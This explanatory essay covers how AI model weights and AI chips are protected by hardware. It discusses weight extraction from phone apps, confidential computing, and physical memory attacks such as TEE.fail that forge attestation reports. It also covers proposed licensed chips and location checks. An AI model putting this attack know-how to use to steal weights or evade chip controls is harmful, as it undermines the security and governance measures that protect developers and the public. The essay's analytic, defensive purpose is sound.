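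For the encrypted models, the team ran the apps on a phone it controlled and searched the memory for decrypted copies. This worked on 66% of the protected apps it tested. Some developers had encrypted their models several times, or encrypted the program code as well, but the models still appeared in memory in readable form. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so a skilled attacker could presumably have extracted more models.

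Most of the models were commercial products for jobs such as recognising faces and reading bank cards. Suppliers often sell the same model to many app developers, and 18 of the extracted models were used in 347 apps. Even if one developer protects a model well, a thief could therefore extract it from another app that protects it poorly. The thief can then resell the model or study it to find a picture that fools a face check.

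The study is six years old and covers app developers, who have no control over the phone their model runs on. Apple designs the chip, the kernel and the model together, so it can protect its weights much better. But an AI model on the iPhone has hundreds of millions of potential attackers, and anyone who extracts the weights can share them with everyone else.

### How a server can run a model its owner cannot read

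Large models run on servers, where chip makers offer a stronger kind of seal called confidential computing. The processor keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory, so that even someone in full control of the server's operating system cannot read it. A developer could use this to run a secret model in another company's data centre:

1. The server's main processor sets aside a protected area for the developer's program. It encrypts everything in that area before writing it to the memory chips, using a key that never leaves the processor.
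2. The main processor and the GPU, the chip that does most of the AI arithmetic, set up an encrypted link, because someone could otherwise listen in on the connection between them.
3. Both chips sign reports of the software they have started, as Android phones do in remote attestation.
4. The developer's own server checks the reports and, if it approves of the software, sends the key that decrypts the weights.
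5. The protected program decrypts the weights and passes them over the encrypted link to the GPU.

In theory, this comes close to a freeze. Only approved software gets the key, the developer can withhold the key the next time the server starts, and the weights are never readable outside the protected area.

Encryption takes some computing power, which limits how much of the machine a designer will cover. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that encrypting a byte takes about 75 basic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and exchanges 3 × 10¹² bytes a second with its own memory, so encrypting all of that traffic would use

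(3 × 10¹² × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11%

of its computing power. The link to the main processor carries much less data and would need only 0.5%. Nvidia encrypts that link on the H100 but leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted, relying on the fact that it sits in the same sealed package as the processor.

### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot in the server. WireTap and TEE.fail record the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM misdirects some of it so that the processor reads the wrong data. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published a few weeks later, works on the current type and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according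 to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

None of these attacks broke the encryption method itself. Intel and AMD encrypt memory so that the same data, written to the same place, always produces the same encrypted result. An eavesdropper who sees a result twice knows the data was the same both times, and with enough matches can work out secrets as the processor uses them. Intel's first version varied the encryption with every write but could cover only a small area of memory, so Intel gave up the variation to protect whole servers.

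Outsiders had estimated that this kind of eavesdropping would cost around $170,000. The TEE.fail board uses ordinary parts that cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). Microsoft made a similar mistake with the original Xbox, when its designers assumed that nobody could listen to a fast connection between two chips.

The most damaging data the researchers extracted were attestation keys, some from fully updated machines. An attacker can use these, like the keys leaked from Android phones, to sign false reports. The researchers signed such reports to run AI programs outside Nvidia's protection while still passing its checks. In the scheme above, the developer's server would accept a false report at step 4 and send the decryption key to a machine whose owner can read everything, even if the GPU itself had no flaw.

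SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Both consider attacks by someone who can open the server to be outside the protection they promise. Half a year before TEE.fail, Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia had not claimed protection against sophisticated physical tampering either.

That position is reasonable for the customers the chip makers had in mind. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company worries mainly about hackers and other tenants, and it can rely on the cloud company to lock the building. The chips offer much less protection to a developer who distrusts the server's owner, because the owner can enter the building and has enough time to fit a circuit board.

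### Chips that need a licence to run

Another group of proposals would use hardware to control what people do with AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggested adding a security module to every high-end AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The modules would first be used to enforce American export controls, and might later help enforce international agreements on AI training. CNAS estimated that leading companies could harden the technology in 18 months to four years.

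RAND, another research institute, published a paper on similar mechanisms the same month. Its Fixed Set proposal would let chips exchange data only within a limited group, so that nobody could join thousands of them to train a very large model.

The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small second processor. All data going in or out passes through the second processor, which checks that the chip is following agreed rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip, for example by blowing many tiny fuses.

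The same processor can force updates. Each licence has a date and names the oldest software version still allowed, and the chip runs only if

*t* − *t*ₗ ≤ *T* and *v* ≥ *v*ₘᵢₙ

where *t* is the current time, *t*ₗ the date of the last licence, *T* how long a licence lasts, *v* the installed version and *v*ₘᵢₙ the oldest version allowed. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of *T*. The operator can carry a licence to the chip by any means, so a data centre with no internet connection can still get one.

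A data centre can live with such an expiry date more easily than a phone owner can, because it has staff to install licences.

FlexHEG chips could also encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other flexHEG chips could decrypt them, and those chips would run the model only with its safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one country could let another run its best model privately but not alter it or pass it on. Of all the proposals here, this comes closest to the freeze described at the start.

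### Building a box that nobody can open

The enclosure is the hardest part. Security companies have sold tamper-proof boxes for decades, but mostly for small, cool-running chips that handle encryption keys. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through the walls to cool it while still keeping probes out.

AI chips also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of them, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta traced most of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Technicians cannot repair a chip inside a box that destroys itself when they open it. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, but then an attacker gets more chips from each successful break-in.

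When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest US government rating for physical security. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older model from IBM, one of the two manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best of today's enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against well-resourced physical attackers, possibly including states, as an unsolved problem.

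The requirements have loosened since the idea first appeared. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) on Yoshua Bengio's website called it essential that even highly sophisticated attackers have no technically viable bypass that leaves the chip usable. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne required only that breaking the rules not be worthwhile for most actors.

Microsoft applied the same test to the Xbox One, but much more money is at stake with AI chips. An advanced chip can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so removing its restrictions for $3,000 would be a bargain for a smuggler, though that price would have deterred almost any game pirate.

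*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip, each of which would check for a current authorisation. Disabling one block would not unlock the chip, so an attack that relies on a single well-aimed fault should be much harder. The approach would help less against a design mistake, because the blocks are identical and would all contain it.

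### The iPhone as a precedent

The proposals make surprisingly little use of the record of phones and consoles. CNAS's summary cites the iPhone as evidence that the technology works, saying that its chips prevent anyone from installing unauthorised apps. CNAS (2024) repeated this claim in December 2024. The claim is too strong, because public jailbreaks existed at the time for some iPhones, including models with permanent boot ROM flaws.

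CNAS warned that commercial versions of such chips are not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It distinguished between owners who mostly cooperate, those who cheat in secret and those who defy the rules openly. For owners who cheat in secret, it suggested that chips might only need to show signs of tampering, provided that inspectors could visit occasionally.

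Rohlf's (2024) critique of the CNAS and RAND papers compared their proposals to the copy protection on films and games. Rohlf accepted that the iPhone's Secure Enclave had largely held up, as CNAS's full report argued, but doubted that this was strong evidence about export controls, because a government that wants AI chips will spend far more on breaking them than anyone spends on an iPhone jailbreak. Rohlf also wanted each additional chip to be as hard to break as the first. A programming mistake shared by all the chips would make the attack easy to repeat, while a separate secret built into the physical structure of each chip would force the attacker to start again every time.

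Petrie and Aarne warn of glitching attacks like those on the Switch, but their example is a cheap microcontroller. Their bibliography includes Apple's page on the Secure Enclave but nothing on jailbreaks. Consoles would have been a useful comparison, since they are the best-documented case of companies trying to control hardware that their customers own. The two fields also share some technology. According to Help Net Security's *Inside console security*, the security processor in AMD's chips grew partly out of the company's earlier work on consoles.

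### Location checks in Congress

In May 2025 US Senator Tom Cotton introduced a much narrower proposal, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether smugglers have moved them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that over a million Nvidia chips weakened for export had reached China through grey markets.

The strictest option in the bill is for the chip to answer a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes a time *t* to come back, the chip is at most

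*d* = *ct* / 2

away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip can answer late but not early, so delaying the reply only makes it look further away. The method does depend on the chip keeping its signing key secret. Someone who extracted the key could leave a cheap computer near the server to answer in the chip's place.

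The bill does not require this method. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department accept periodic inspections instead, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who writes as an amateur, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know the date can hide things.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In mid-November, Congress was still deciding whether to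 include the bill in its annual defence act, with a final text due in December. The bill would help officials find smuggled chips but would not control which models those chips run.

### One stolen model or a thousand freed chips

| What the maker hands over | Who holds it | Attacker's likely budget | Can anyone inspect it? | What one success opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game console | Tens of millions of owners | Spare time and some equipment | No | One console for a glitch, every similar console for a published key or software flaw |
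| Phone | Hundreds of millions of owners | A hobbyist's, or millions of dollars for a spyware maker | No | Phones with the same flaw |
| Model sealed in an app | Everyone who installs the app | Almost nothing | No | The weights, for everybody |
| Model on confidential servers | A few companies or governments | From about $1,000 plus a server to a state's budget | If the contract allows it | The weights, for whoever receives them |
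| AI chip that enforces rules | Data centres, some in rival countries | Up to a state's budget | Only if the host agrees | One chip, unless all share a flaw |

The attacker's aim matters as much as the type of device. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing data may require breaking into only one device, while escaping a licensing scheme could require altering thousands or millions of chips.

Inspections therefore protect against one much better than the other. If an owner has altered a share *f* of a large number of chips and inspectors examine *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about

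1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If inspectors examine 50 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, they have a 99.5% chance of catching an owner who has altered 1,000 of them to escape a licence. If the owner has opened just one chip to steal a model, their chance is 0.5%, and the owner might report that chip as lost before they arrive. Console makers had no such inspections, but they also never had to worry about a customer with 10,000 consoles and a government's help.

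### A million owners or a hundred

Limiting how many people hold a secret seems an obvious way to protect it. Suppose that each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting it, independently of the others. With a million holders, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

With 100 holders, the chance of a leak is about 0.1%. By this estimate, a model on millions of phones would almost certainly leak, while a model held in 100 data centres almost certainly would not.

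The calculation wrongly assumes that all holders are equally dangerous. Its odds are based on hobbyists, who have little in common with an intelligence agency that has a laboratory and a budget for ruined chips. If 99 of the 100 holders are ordinary companies and the last is a state with a one in three chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 0.1% to 33.4%, nearly all of it due to the state. If one state holds all 100 chips, there is only one attacker, but it has 99 spares to practise on.

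The holders' chances are also not independent, because they are all attacking the same design. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the design contains a mistake that any serious attempt will find, and there is no other way in. The chance that someone succeeds is then 20%, whether there are ten serious attackers or ten thousand. The Xbox One fits this example better than the simple formula. At odds of 1 in 100,000 each, hundreds of its tens of millions of owners should have broken it, but more than twelve years passed before anyone publicly did.

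A break is also harder to notice when few people hold the sealed model or chip. Hobbyists usually announce the flaws they find, so the maker can fix them, but a state that extracted a model's weights would probably keep quiet and use them. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding security flaws in existing AI chips. This would give outside researchers a reason to look, and give chip makers some of the warning that console makers get from hobbyists for free.
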